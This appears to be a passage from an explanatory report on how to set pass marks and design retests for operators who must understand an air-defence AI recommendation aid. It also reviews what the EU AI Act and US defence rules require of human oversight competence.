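Pass marks of 70%, 80% and 90% all sound reasonable. The Angoff method bases the mark on the test questions. A panel of expert judges imagines a candidate who is only just good enough for the job. For each question, every judge estimates the chance that this candidate would answer correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates is that judge's pass mark, and the panel uses the average. This example has three judges and four questions about the aid.

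| Question | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which input gave Track A the most points? | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Will the aid flag Track B? | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Will the aid flag Track C? | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| From this display alone, would the flag stand if Track A levelled off? | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Pass mark out of 4** | **3.20** | **3.00** | **2.95** | **3.05** |

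A mark of 3.05 out of 4 corresponds to 15.25 out of 20, so the unit would have to choose between 15 and 16. In many versions of the method, the judges revise their estimates after discussing them and seeing how real candidates did on each question.

Judges find it hard to imagine a candidate who is only just good enough, and people who know an answer well tend to underestimate how hard the question is. A panel of air-defence officers may also share the candidates' wrong ideas about the aid, so at least some judges need to know how it works. The false-rule experiment can be used to check the panel's pass mark. If many cadets with the false rule would pass, the unit should change the questions or raise the mark.

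A pass mark based on how other people score does not solve the problem. The 12-question literacy test has norms from 2,131 German-speaking adults, with a median of 8 and cut points at 4 and 11 for low and high scorers. These figures show how a person compares with other adults. If most of a unit believed that the aid flags fast, descending aircraft, an operator with the same belief would be average. Verí found no evidence to justify a pass mark for workplace AI use on any of the tests in that review.

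### Mistakes that should fail a candidate outright

A high total score can hide a dangerous belief, because strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Verí describes rules that prevent strengths from offsetting certain failures, including rules that automatically fail a candidate for certain behaviour, but notes that nobody has tested whether such rules improve decisions about who is ready.

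Competent people also make mistakes. Suppose a test has five critical yes-or-no questions, and a competent operator has a 3% chance of misreading each one. If a single mistake means failure, about 14% of competent operators will fail. If the tester asks two versions of each question and fails only candidates who miss both versions of the same one, the figure falls to about 0.5%. An operator with a firm wrong belief will usually still fail, because they will miss both versions.

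Guessers have a 24% chance of passing under the second rule, compared with 3% under the first. That matters little if the test also has a total pass mark that guessers almost never reach. The tester should still ask a candidate who gets both versions wrong to explain their answers, because the unit needs to know which belief to correct. Confidence ratings can help identify such beliefs, but a pass mark gives candidates a reason to misstate their confidence.

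### Leaked questions and teaching to the test

Candidates can pass a prediction test by memorising the aid's sixteen answers. Instructors can cause the same problem unintentionally, because they will teach Track C if they know that the test always covers it.

A unit can detect whether its test questions have leaked, or whether training has narrowed to fit them, by adding a few new questions to every test. Suppose candidates get 95% of the old questions right but only 70% of the new ones, although earlier candidates found the two sets equally hard in a trial. One of these problems has probably occurred, and the unit should retire the old questions and judge the candidates by the new ones.

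Verí considers vocabulary questions especially easy to coach, and suggests using scenarios in which one fact changes partway through. For example, halfway through an air-defence exercise, the tester could announce that the receiver has been reporting silence for every aircraft since noon. Operators would need to understand the rule, not just memorise a list of tracks, to work out which earlier flags to reconsider.

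### When to test again

An operator may use the aid every day and still forget how to recognise its mistakes, because on most days it makes none. The unit can find a suitable interval for retesting by retesting one randomly chosen group after a month, another after three months and a third after six. The groups need to contain different people because taking a test also refreshes the memory.

Airlines offer two models for repeated testing. In the European Union, airline pilots normally take a proficiency check in a simulator every six months and a check on an ordinary flight every year. Much of the simulator check consists of set events, such as an engine failure during take-off. These make pilots easy to compare, but pilots can rehearse them. Some airlines instead use evidence-based training, in which instructors observe pilots in varied scenarios and grade them on broad competencies, such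 as managing the flight path through automation. Pilots can rehearse less, but the results depend more on the instructors, so it matters more that instructors agree with each other. A unit with a recommendation aid could give operators a short fixed test of the scoring rule every few months and grade how they check recommendations during its normal exercises.

A change to the AI calls for a new test, regardless of the date. Suppose an update raises the aid's threshold from 4 points to 5. The aid will no longer flag silent aircraft with only one other sign, such as Track C, but its recommendations for the other 13 patterns will not change. An operator who never heard about the update would score 81% on a test of all 16 patterns and could pass it.

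The unit should therefore run the old and new versions on the same logged tracks and test operators mainly on the tracks where the recommendations differ. An update can also change the basis of recommendations without changing the recommendations themselves. If silence were worth 4 points and the threshold rose to 5, the aid would still flag the same aircraft. Operators could still predict its recommendations, but the answer key for their explanations would be out of date. Verí advises test writers to keep dated versions of questions about particular tools, because changes to the tools can make a question easier or harder.

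### What the rules require

The main rules on human oversight of AI in Europe and in US defence call for understanding or training, but none prescribes a test of whether a person knows why an AI system made a recommendation.

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring that knowledge. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition of July 2026, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in such a way that the people overseeing them are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to understand the systems' capacities and limitations, interpret their output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises these as things that oversight staff should be able to do. But Article 14 places the duty on the provider and does not specify how to find out whether a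 particular person can do them.

*Article 26* requires deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use such systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as the necessary support. The article does not define competence or set a pass mark. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies often point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. A validated test would provide evidence of competence, which a chart showing who has authority does not. Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's logs for at least six months if they control them, and a tester can use these logs to write questions and answer keys.

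For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. In Skitka's flying experiment, adding a second crew member did not significantly reduce the number of wrong instructions that people followed, but those pairs worked together rather than checking separately.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include ranking job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also softened a more general duty that already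 applied, so organisations now have to take measures that support the development of their staff's AI literacy, rather than ensure that staff have enough of it.

The Commission still has to write guidelines on how to apply both articles, and these could cover competence in more detail. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) concludes that effective safeguards will depend on further research into how people and AI interact.

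Aviation is handled separately. The 2026 regulation requires the EU to take into account the part of the Act that contains Article 14 when it adopts certain aviation rules about AI safety components. The requirement does not extend to the part that contains Article 26, so it covers system design more directly than the user's competence. Similarly, under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's March 2024 guidance on machine learning, developers should provide explanations that users can understand, but the guidance sets no examination for users.

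The AI Act excludes systems that serve only military purposes, so it would not cover the air-defence aid. The January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires realistic testing of the weapon system, interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, and training on what the system can and cannot do. The department's December 2024 manual covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems. Neither document sets a pass mark for individual operators.
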